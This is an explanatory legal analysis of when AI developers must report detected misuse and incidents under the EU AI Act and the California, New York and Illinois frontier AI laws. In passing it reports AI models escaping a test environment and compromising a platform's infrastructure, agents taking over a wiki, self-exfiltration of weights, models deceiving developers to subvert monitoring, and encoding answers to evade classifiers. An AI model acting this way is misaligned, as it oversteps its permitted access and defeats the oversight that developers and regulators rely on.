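# When detected AI misuse must be reported under EU and US frontier AI laws

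## The laws, the companies they bind and how misuse is found

Detected misuse is a person's harmful or forbidden use of an AI model that the model's provider has noticed, whether or not it led to harm. AI companies deal with it routinely, mostly by closing accounts. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws that require developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, to report certain incidents to a government body.

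Suppose a company's monitoring team finds a user asking a model for help with a weapon, bans the account and keeps the logs. These laws usually don't require the company to tell a government. All four require a report only when harm has already happened, apart from one provision in the state laws about models that deceive their developers, and a company that bans an account rarely has proof of harm. The company may still have to reassess its model's risks, and these laws don't stop it from calling the police.

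### How misuse comes to light

Detection usually starts with classifiers, smaller models trained to score text for signs of a particular danger, which scan users' requests and the model's answers in real time. A high score can block an answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who decides whether the user is a novelist, a safety tester or someone planning harm. Investigators then look for other accounts that share the first one's payment card, network address or habits of phrasing. Other cases come from outside the company, such as when a victim forwards a threatening message, a security researcher finds calls to the company's model inside a piece of malware, or police find chat logs on a suspect's laptop. These tips tend to be more useful than their number suggests, because they often reveal what happened after the conversation ended.

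The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives the most detail on what a company should watch. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists methods that include reporting channels for users, bug bounties, checks of code repositories and social media, privacy-preserving logs, and tracking of breaches of the usage rules and the resulting incidents. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions. The US laws prescribe no method, so each large developer largely sets its own standard of detection. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages the most serious risks. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents" (the state laws' term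 for the events a developer must report).

Monitoring misses some misuse whatever the standard. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. A business that builds an app on another company's model may pass along its users' requests without identifying the users, and some contracts limit how long logs are kept.

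After a ban, the company has a transcript and some account data, so it knows what the user asked for, what the model supplied and what the filters blocked. It often does not know who the user is, whether they tried out what they learned, or whether they moved to a competitor's model. Most importantly, it does not know whether anyone was harmed. The legal definitions depend on facts the company lacks, including whether there was an injury or loss, what part the model played in causing it and, in the US laws, whether the user could have found the same information elsewhere.

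Under the state laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident, not from when it happens, and no state law expressly requires a company to find out what a banned user did next. This gives companies an incentive not to investigate further, because doing so may create a reporting duty they would not otherwise have had.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four listed kinds of harm. Providers report to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

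The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

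The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, contains much of the practical detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing does not affect whether the Act applies to a company, but a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

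In September 2026, the Commission's list named 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incidents. Meta declined to sign in 2025, as Bertuzzi reported, and was still not listed a year later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not listed either. Some of the smaller signatories may never have signed the safety chapter, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk.

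### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share their central definitions almost word for word because New York and Illinois modelled theirs on California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies getting some means of checking it. The paper concludes that California still has work to do to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

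All three laws bind a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is somewhat unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model is itself a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

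Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. A young company that trained a frontier model before it had the revenue to count as large would break the law by not reporting, but would face no civil penalty under these statutes. The duty also depends on the model. If a criminal uses a model trained below the threshold for frontier models, no report is required, even if one of the biggest companies developed it, though California and Illinois encourage one.

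**California.** SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires reports to go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that is open to the public as well as to developers, so a victim or a researcher can report a company that has filed nothing. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must produce anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027, and there may be no official count of company reports until the first one appears. From the same date, the state's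 Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which could change which companies are covered.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced its text (Wiley Rein, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Descriptions of the 2025 version, which had a separate category of "safety incident", are out of date. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027 to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The new office can also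 make rules and consider further reporting requirements, which could widen the reporting duty without a new statute (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The maximum fines match New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and an annual independent audit following in 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later start date, so the duty to report appears to begin when the law takes effect. From then on, a developer could have to report one incident in three states.

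Fines can be much larger in the EU than in the US. For a company just over the $500 million line, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is negligible. The EU maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million. In California and Illinois, whistleblower protection may do more than the fine to enforce reporting. Both states bar developers from punishing employees responsible for incident risk who tell the authorities about a violation, and such an employee may be the only person in a position to know that a report is missing.

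As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state frontier laws. The lawsuits described in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* challenge other statutes, Colorado's AI Act and a California law on training data. Drafts in Congress would override state AI laws, including a House draft with a three-year bar (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and a Senate version (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expect the patchwork of state rules to outlast the November midterm elections.

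Each state law lets state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with at least substantially equivalent incident reporting, which developers may then follow instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that includes independent audits. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In Latham & Watkins' view, the administration would have to add requirements on audits, incident reports and risk assessment before a federal scheme could substitute for the Illinois law.

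### Reporting, reassessment and voluntary disclosure

When a company announces that it has caught someone misusing its model, it is seldom safe to assume, as readers often do, that a law required the announcement. It helps to distinguish what the company must report, what it must do internally and what it chooses to disclose.

When an event fits a legal definition, the company has a duty to report it to a particular government body by a deadline. Whether the duty applies depends on what happened, and mostly on who or what was harmed, because the user's intentions, however alarming, do not determine this by themselves.

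A duty to reassess risk requires a company to re-examine its model and decide whether the safeguards still suffice, and it can arise even when nobody was hurt. Under the Code of Practice, a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, can require a signatory to review its safety framework early. In the US, the trigger for reassessment comes largely from the developer's own framework, which state law requires large developers to follow. A blocked request for help with a pathogen could therefore lead to weeks of new testing without any incident report to a government.

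Voluntary disclosure is anything a company tells others without being legally required to, such as a threat report on its website, a warning to a rival or a call to the police about a frightening user. A public post does not show that the law required a report, and it does not replace a report that the law does require. Even in voluntary disclosures, the three state laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

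## What the EU AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which contains the reporting duty for models with systemic risk, also obliges providers to track and document serious incidents. They must report "without undue delay". The meaning of "serious incident" comes from Article 3(49), which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

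- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of EU-law obligations whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission has explained terms such as "serious" and "irreversible" at length only for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit and medicine. Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the Commission put its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* out for consultation in September 2025. The draft expressly does not cover the reporting duty in Article 55. But both duties use the same definition, so the draft is the best available evidence of how the Commission would read these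 terms for a frontier model.

The draft guidance is also unfinished, and several of its lists end in empty brackets. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the amendments in November 2025, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December 2026. On incidents under Article 55 itself, the Commission appears to have published only a reporting template and, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), one paragraph of interpretation.

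### Whether misuse is an "incident" at all

The definition refers to an AI system, but Article 55 binds providers of models. In the Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and tools. The European Commission's guidelines replace "system" with "model", so the AI Office applies the same test, with the same four harms, when a general-purpose AI model is involved. No one seems to defend the literal reading, which would leave Article 55(1)(c) with nothing to apply to. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has announced that it will follow the guidelines when it does.

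Misuse is harder to classify because a model that helps a criminal may be working exactly as designed. The Act does not define "incident". The draft guidance describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives examples such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. A model that writes a competent phishing email on request has not deviated in this sense. If that description were complete, much misuse would not count as an incident, whatever harm it caused.

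It probably isn't complete. The same passage of the draft cites the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event where the development or use of a system results in actual harm, and the Commission wrote that it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, supports the same reading. It describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The recital doesn't restrict "use" to proper use, and a later sentence mentions "malicious use". A recital can't create a duty, but EU courts rely on recitals to interpret unclear articles.

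The Code of Practice also supports this reading. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". A signatory's report must cover "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", and users circumvent safeguards on purpose. This requirement would be strange if misuse could never lead to a serious incident.

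Misuse may also count as "malfunctioning". Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions when it falls short of the performance its provider has documented, both for its intended purpose and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a provider has documented that its model refuses to help with dangerous pathogens, and a user gets it to help, that is arguably a malfunction, even if the user is at fault.

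In one paragraph of the draft, the European Commission proposed to limit causation to cases within a system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to exclude "wrong, unexpected use" by users. A provider that would rather not report could rely on this limit, but it probably excludes very little for a frontier developer. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A company that has trained a classifier to catch questions about nerve agents and forbids fraud in its terms of service has foreseen both. The argument might still work for a kind of abuse that nobody in the industry had foreseen.

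### What "directly or indirectly leads to" requires

Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause of harm if, more likely than not, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it.

If a man poisons a relative after a chatbot tells him the dose, the provider may say that its model made no difference because he could have found the same figure in a pharmacology textbook. But without the model he might have used another substance or waited another month, and then the death "in its concrete form" would not have happened. Read this way, the test covers many cases. Article 3(49) also has no exception for information that was freely available elsewhere, although the US state laws do take such availability into account.

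The draft illustrates indirect causation with cases such as a system that misreads a medical image, so that a doctor gives the wrong treatment, and a recruitment tool that discards good candidates before the employer sees them. In all of its examples, someone relies in good faith on a bad output. In misuse, the output is usually correct and the user means harm. Many legal systems treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier contributor and the result. The draft contains no such rule, and one would be hard to reconcile with the word "indirectly" and with recital 115. But the Commission has given no example in which a user acted criminally, so a provider can't be sure that harm from deliberate misuse counts as indirectly caused by the system.

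Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, which sets the reporting deadlines, it is enough for signatories to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between the model and the harm, but the harm itself must have occurred. If police find a killer's chat logs, for example, the company doesn't have to wait for a trial to establish that its model contributed to the death before reporting it.

### How serious the harm must be

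A single death can make an incident serious, and so can serious harm to one person's health. The draft sets a fairly low threshold for serious health harm, using a list the Commission adapted from EU guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening injury, any condition that requires a hospital stay, even temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant activities of daily life. The Code also counts both mental and physical harm. A stabbing that puts the victim in hospital would qualify if the attacker had planned it with a model's help and the causal test were met.

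For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the second condition excludes far more than the first. The draft counts a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatens lives or disrupts social and economic activity, which any large blackout does. Examples of irreversible disruption include destroying specialised equipment that is not readily available, contaminating water or soil, disabling a substation that would take years to replace, and permanently losing essential records such as patient data or civil registries. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week therefore falls under (b) if the records are permanently lost, but not if the hospital can restore everything from backups. If a patient dies during that week, (a) applies whether or not the records can be restored.

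If a provider does not know within days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still wants an initial report. The draft also draws on the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which requires operators of essential services to report significant incidents to national authorities. If an operator has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and the AI provider learns that its system caused it, the Commission would also count the disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act, provided it is irreversible.

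The property test is the least satisfactory part of the draft. Damage is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of repair is "not decisive" but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test works for a burnt-out transformer but poorly for money, which has no purchase price and which a fraudster takes without damaging it. The Commission's other factors help a little, since they include the effect on people's livelihoods, and a footnote adds that seriousness should generally reflect the scale of the harm and its monetary value. A scam that empties thousands of pensioners' accounts is surely serious in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether it counts as "harm to property" under Article 3(49). The test for environmental harm is clearer because its criteria (how large the damage is, how long it lasts and whether nature can recover) come from existing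 environmental law, but such harm is unlikely to come up often in misuse cases.

Point (c), on fundamental rights, is the only one of the four without the word "serious". The European Commission's draft still applies a seriousness threshold to it. The draft would require a report only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that call for no action. That is sensible policy, but the Act's text gives it only modest support. The OECD's definition of a serious incident, which the draft reproduces in a footnote, refers to a "serious" violation of human rights. The EU's lawmakers used a very similar list and omitted "serious" only from this item, which a court might regard as deliberate.

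### Attempts and near misses

In all of these cases, the harm has already happened. Article 3(49) covers an incident that "leads to" harm, but lawmakers used wider wording elsewhere. Article 3(61) defines a "widespread infringement" as conduct that has harmed people's collective interests or "is likely to harm" them. Under the NIS2 Directive, an incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption or is capable of causing it. Because Article 3(49) has no such wording, a user who asks for help with a bomb and gets none has not produced a serious incident, and neither has one who gets a full answer but is arrested on the way to the target.

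This can change after the company has closed the account. If a harm surfaces months later and the company has reason to suspect a link, the duty to report arises then. Signatories to the Code commit to reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to telling users and other outsiders how to report them. They must also investigate the causes and effects of the incidents they find. The Code therefore leaves less room than the US state laws for a company to ban someone and then avoid learning what that person did next.

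The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the term appears nowhere in the Act, and compares the result to a two-tier structure, with a high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for tracking. A near miss matters mainly as a ground for reassessing a model's risks. Signatories include near misses in an incident report to the AI Office only if a serious incident also occurs, because the report must then cover any patterns connected to that incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses".

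The Code leaves signatories to decide how close to causing harm an event must come to count as a near miss. A trained chemist who extracts half a synthesis route before a filter blocks the rest could well have gone on to cause deaths, while a teenager who asks the same question out of bravado, with no laboratory and no understanding of the answer, could have done so only in a very loose sense of "could".

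### Whether a cybersecurity breach counts by itself

Hacking as such is not among the Act's four harms. Yet Measure 9.3 of the Code gives signatories five days to report when the involvement of their model led to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Exfiltration here means the removal of the weights from secure storage, by an intruder or by the model itself. Such a breach is the only event in the measure that does not come from Article 3(49). Under the glossary of the same chapter, the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation of a term that Article 3 defines, such as "serious incident". This makes it harder to tell whether a breach that causes none of the four harms counts as a serious incident.

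On a narrow reading, Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for incidents that already count as serious. A signatory would have to report a breach within five days if it also caused one of the four harms, and otherwise would not have to report it. The five-day deadline would still matter on this reading, because a hack that wrecked expensive machinery would otherwise fall under the fifteen-day limit for property damage. But copying a model's weights, the measure's first example of a breach, injures nobody and leaves the owner's copy in working order, so it would hardly ever be a serious incident under the draft's property test. The drafters are unlikely to have named an example they meant to exclude, which counts against the narrow reading.

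The AI Office reads the duty more broadly. In its guidelines, the European Commission stated that the duty to report serious incidents covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", again with exfiltration and cyberattacks as examples. It then introduced the four harms with the words "apart from this", so the AI Office treats breaches as an additional category. The Commission justified this by saying that breaches may have implications for two other duties in Article 55, to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. That is a rather weak basis for adding to a statutory definition, because an event can be relevant to both duties without being a "serious incident" under Article 3(49).

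The Code gives the AI Office some help, because its recitals call for an interpretation that serves the goal of reducing systemic risk. Signatories also accept that the chapter should be read "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance". The guidelines interpret the Act itself, so they also matter to companies that did not sign the Code. The regulator would apply the same interpretation to a provider such as Meta, which Measure 9.3 does not bind.

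Even if the AI Office is right, it is unclear whether the rule covers breaches of the provider's systems, breaches of other people's systems, or both. A break-in at the provider's data centre is clearly "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but that phrase less naturally describes a customer using the model to break into a stranger's network. Measure 9.3 fits the customer's case better, because it requires the model's "involvement" to have led to the breach. It fits an ordinary theft of weights less well, because the model is what is stolen and would not normally be said to have led to the theft.

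| What counts as a reportable breach | An intruder copies the provider's model weights | A user breaks into another company with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Only a breach that causes one of the Act's four harms | No report, except in unusual cases | Report only if one of the four harms follows |
| Also any serious breach of the provider's own model or infrastructure | Report | Report only if one of the four harms follows |
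| Also any serious breach of someone else's systems to which the model contributed | Report | Report |

Requiring one of the four harms is the most faithful reading of the Act, and a court could well adopt it. But a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading for stolen weights, because the body that can fine it has put the opposite view in writing. For misuse, shown in the last column, the question is unsettled. The AI Office's wording can be read to cover attacks on third parties, but nothing in the guidelines shows that anyone intended this. The choice of reading also affects what counts as a near miss. If any serious intrusion counts as a serious incident, a hacking attempt that the provider stops in time is a near miss. If only the four harms count, the attempt is a near miss only when the intrusion could have gone on to cause one of them.

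Companies' behaviour in 2026 has not clarified this. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis found it hard to place that case under any of the four harms, and the Commission has not disclosed which provision the report relied on. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be.

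One company's filings are weak evidence of what the law requires, since a provider may report just to be safe. The Code encourages this by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this principle to the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying the authority does not automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

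### Stolen personal data

If breaches do not count by themselves, the theft of a customer database by a hacker using a model must be reported only if it amounts to one of the four harms. The most likely candidate is point (c). The Charter protects personal data as a fundamental right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives effect to that right, so its obligations are of the kind that (c) covers. But someone must have infringed one of those obligations, and it is hard to say who did.

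A thief who copies and sorts other people's data in order to blackmail them has no lawful basis for doing so, but may fall outside the GDPR's reach. The GDPR applies to those outside the EU only in limited circumstances, mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour. An extortion gang on another continent may do neither, although searching stolen files for embarrassing secrets could, at a stretch, be called monitoring. The hacked company may also have breached the GDPR, which requires it to keep data secure. However, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful break-in does not by itself prove that the victim's security was inadequate. An AI provider looking at one user's transcripts cannot tell whether the company broke the law.

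Scale is a further obstacle if the Commission's draft is a guide. The theft of millions of patients' records would presumably interfere with privacy "on a large scale", but the theft of a small firm's payroll would not. Most of the draft's examples under (c) concern discrimination by the AI system itself. However, one involves an insurance tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases without consent, so the Commission accepts that misuse of personal data can qualify. The Commission also acknowledged that reports under the AI Act may overlap with the GDPR's notices of personal data breaches and promised to explain later how the two fit together, which suggests that some data breaches can be serious incidents.

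The route is thus plausible for a very large theft of sensitive data about people in the EU, at least where the GDPR applies to the thief or the victim's security was clearly negligent. It mostly fails for an ordinary theft of business data, and it doesn't cover trade secrets or source code that contain no personal data.

### Harm outside the EU

Article 3(49) does not limit where the harm must occur. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, including California. But that rule determines who must report, and does not settle whether they must report a death in Texas to EU authorities.

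There are decent arguments for counting only harm within the EU. Article 1 says the Act's purpose includes protection against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". The definition of systemic risk, which is the reason these models carry extra duties, requires a significant impact on the Union market. The parallel duty in Article 73 requires providers to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, which implies that the incident occurred within the EU.

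Article 55 has no such phrase, though, and its reports go to a central office that supervises the model as a whole. A model that helps someone make a poison in Brazil will do the same in Belgium, and the Code requires signatories to investigate incidents so that they can assess such risks. The AI Office's category of cybersecurity breaches also suggests that incidents outside the EU count. It covers attacks on a model's physical infrastructure without mentioning location, and much of that infrastructure is in the United States. If the AI Office wants reports of break-ins at American data centres, it would presumably want reports of deaths in America too.

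The answer may also differ by type of harm. Point (c) depends on EU law and so needs a connection to the EU. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which concerns essential services in the member states, so it would be awkward to apply that definition to a foreign power grid. Death, injury and property damage have no such tie to the EU. Neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines address whether they count when they occur abroad, and the draft on Article 73 only explains which member state's authority to notify. A signatory would lose little by reporting a death abroad. It has a respectable argument for not reporting one, but could cite no official statement in its defence.

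## What California and New York count as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models, within 15 days against New York's 72 hours. The statute, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of event that qualify:

1. someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
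2. harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. someone dies or suffers bodily injury through loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Misuse by a user usually counts as a critical safety incident only if it qualifies as harm from a catastrophic risk. The other categories involve stolen weights, a model escaping control, or a model deceiving its developer, and none of these happens when a user asks a model for something harmful and gets it.

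### Weights, loss of control and deception

A person using a chatbot can't access or change the model's weights, even by logging in with a stolen password or by talking the model past its safeguards, which only changes its answers in that conversation. The provision on weights would apply to someone who steals a copy of a model, runs it without the developer's filters and uses it to injure someone. One injured person is enough, but the developer would have to learn that its stolen model played a part when it can no longer see how the model is being used.

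Models with published weights are a harder case. Anyone may download them, so access is authorised, but a licence may forbid users from removing the safeguards. If someone removes them anyway and injures a person with the modified model, the developer may have to report an unauthorised "modification".

A theft of weights that injures nobody is not reportable, however much the model cost to train. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition that also covers thefts of weights leading to property damage or loss (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*). That definition helps determine which employees the rules protect, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

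SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The legislature probably did not intend the term to cover a model that a user has talked out of its safeguards, though one could argue that the developer has lost control of that model. The bill's findings distinguish "malicious uses" from "malfunctions". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, puts loss of control among the malfunctions and describes it as models acting harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". A model that follows a criminal's instructions has a human overseer. The argument for loss of control is stronger if a criminal's AI agent goes well beyond its instructions and injures someone, because the statute does not specify whose control must be lost.

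The provision on deception is the only one that requires no harm. It concerns a model's conduct towards its developer, so a user who lies to the model or uses a false name does not trigger it. It might overlap with misuse in one case, where a user tells a model to write its answers in a code that the developer's classifiers cannot read. The model is then arguably deceiving its developer, and the text does not require the idea to be the model's own. The developer would still need evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought this the hardest element to satisfy in the one incident they examined. They also warned that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

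### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above a certain size, to which the developer would contribute materially by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. The definition can cover misuse because SB 53 defines "deployment" to include making a model available to others, so a developer's decision to offer the model can contribute to harm that a user inflicts on purpose.

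The size threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so money in a bank account presumably counts, which makes large frauds easier to fit here than under the European Commission's draft test for property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count, even if hackers cripple a company and its market value drops by $5 billion. The definition does not mention repair bills or lost business, which often make up much of the cost of an attack.

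**Weapons.** The first kind of conduct is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This part of the definition best fits human misuse, because the model only has to help a person, not act alone. Guns and ordinary explosives are not covered, so a bombing that a user plans with a model's help and carries out in person is not a catastrophic risk under this heading, however many people die. The statute does not define "expert-level". The natural comparison is with what a specialist could have told the user, so a school-level explanation of a poison would fall short even if it were enough for a crude attack.

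**Autonomous attacks and crimes.** The second kind covers cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them, but only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which covers many frauds. The supervising human does not have to work for the developer, so an attack falls outside the definition if a criminal watches it and approves each step, but inside it if the criminal starts an agent and leaves it to run unattended. This is an odd distinction, since the supervised attack may well do more damage. A possible reason appears in the committee's September analysis, which describes the listed conduct as things that once required expert knowledge and emphasises that frontier models can commit crimes with little or no human prompting.

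Much real misuse falls between these extremes, with a person choosing the target and checking in occasionally. The law does not specify how much human involvement is "meaningful", and it does not define "cyberattack". Breaking into a network and wrecking it must count, but it is less clear whether scanning a network for weaknesses or copying files without damaging anything does. The condition that the conduct would be a crime if a human did it applies only to the other listed offences, so a cyberattack apparently need not be criminal.

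**Evading control.** The third kind of incident is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". As with loss of control, ordinary misuse rarely qualifies, because the model is doing what its user wants.

Because a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", a developer whose pre-release tests found no useful weapons capability might argue after a disaster that the risk was not foreseeable, and so no catastrophic risk had materialised, even if hundreds of people had died. SB 53 does not specify whether to judge foreseeability at the time of release or with later knowledge. The developer's argument would be weaker if its monitoring had already caught other users attempting the same thing.

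Three exclusions narrow the definition further. One is for lawful activity of the federal government. Another is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This second exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The exclusion that matters most for misuse covers information that the public could already find "in a substantially similar form" in a source other than a foundation model. If a poisoner kills 60 people with a recipe that the model repeated from a chemistry textbook, the developer has nothing to report. A rival's chatbot does not count as such a source. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply when the model carried out the attack itself.

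The scope of the exclusion depends heavily on the phrase "substantially similar form". Much dangerous knowledge is public only in pieces, spread across dozens of papers, and assembling it takes the training to recognise which ones matter. The committee's September analysis argues that the new danger is a model's ability to do this assembly. A search engine might point someone towards the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesise the material and guide the user through making one. On that view, a step-by-step protocol drawn from scattered sources is not in substantially similar form to those sources, so the exclusion does not apply. This seems right, and it brings the exclusion close to a test of uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other sources give. But the developer must judge how scattered the sources were, probably within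 days of an attack, and has a strong incentive to find that they were not scattered, because that would favour applying the exclusion.

### What lawmakers cut in 2025

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered much more misuse. The table compares the 8 July 2025 draft, as described in the same committee's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025), with the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September.

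| Element | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, weights | Reportable with or without harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
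| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Harm counted together | From a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | From a single incident |
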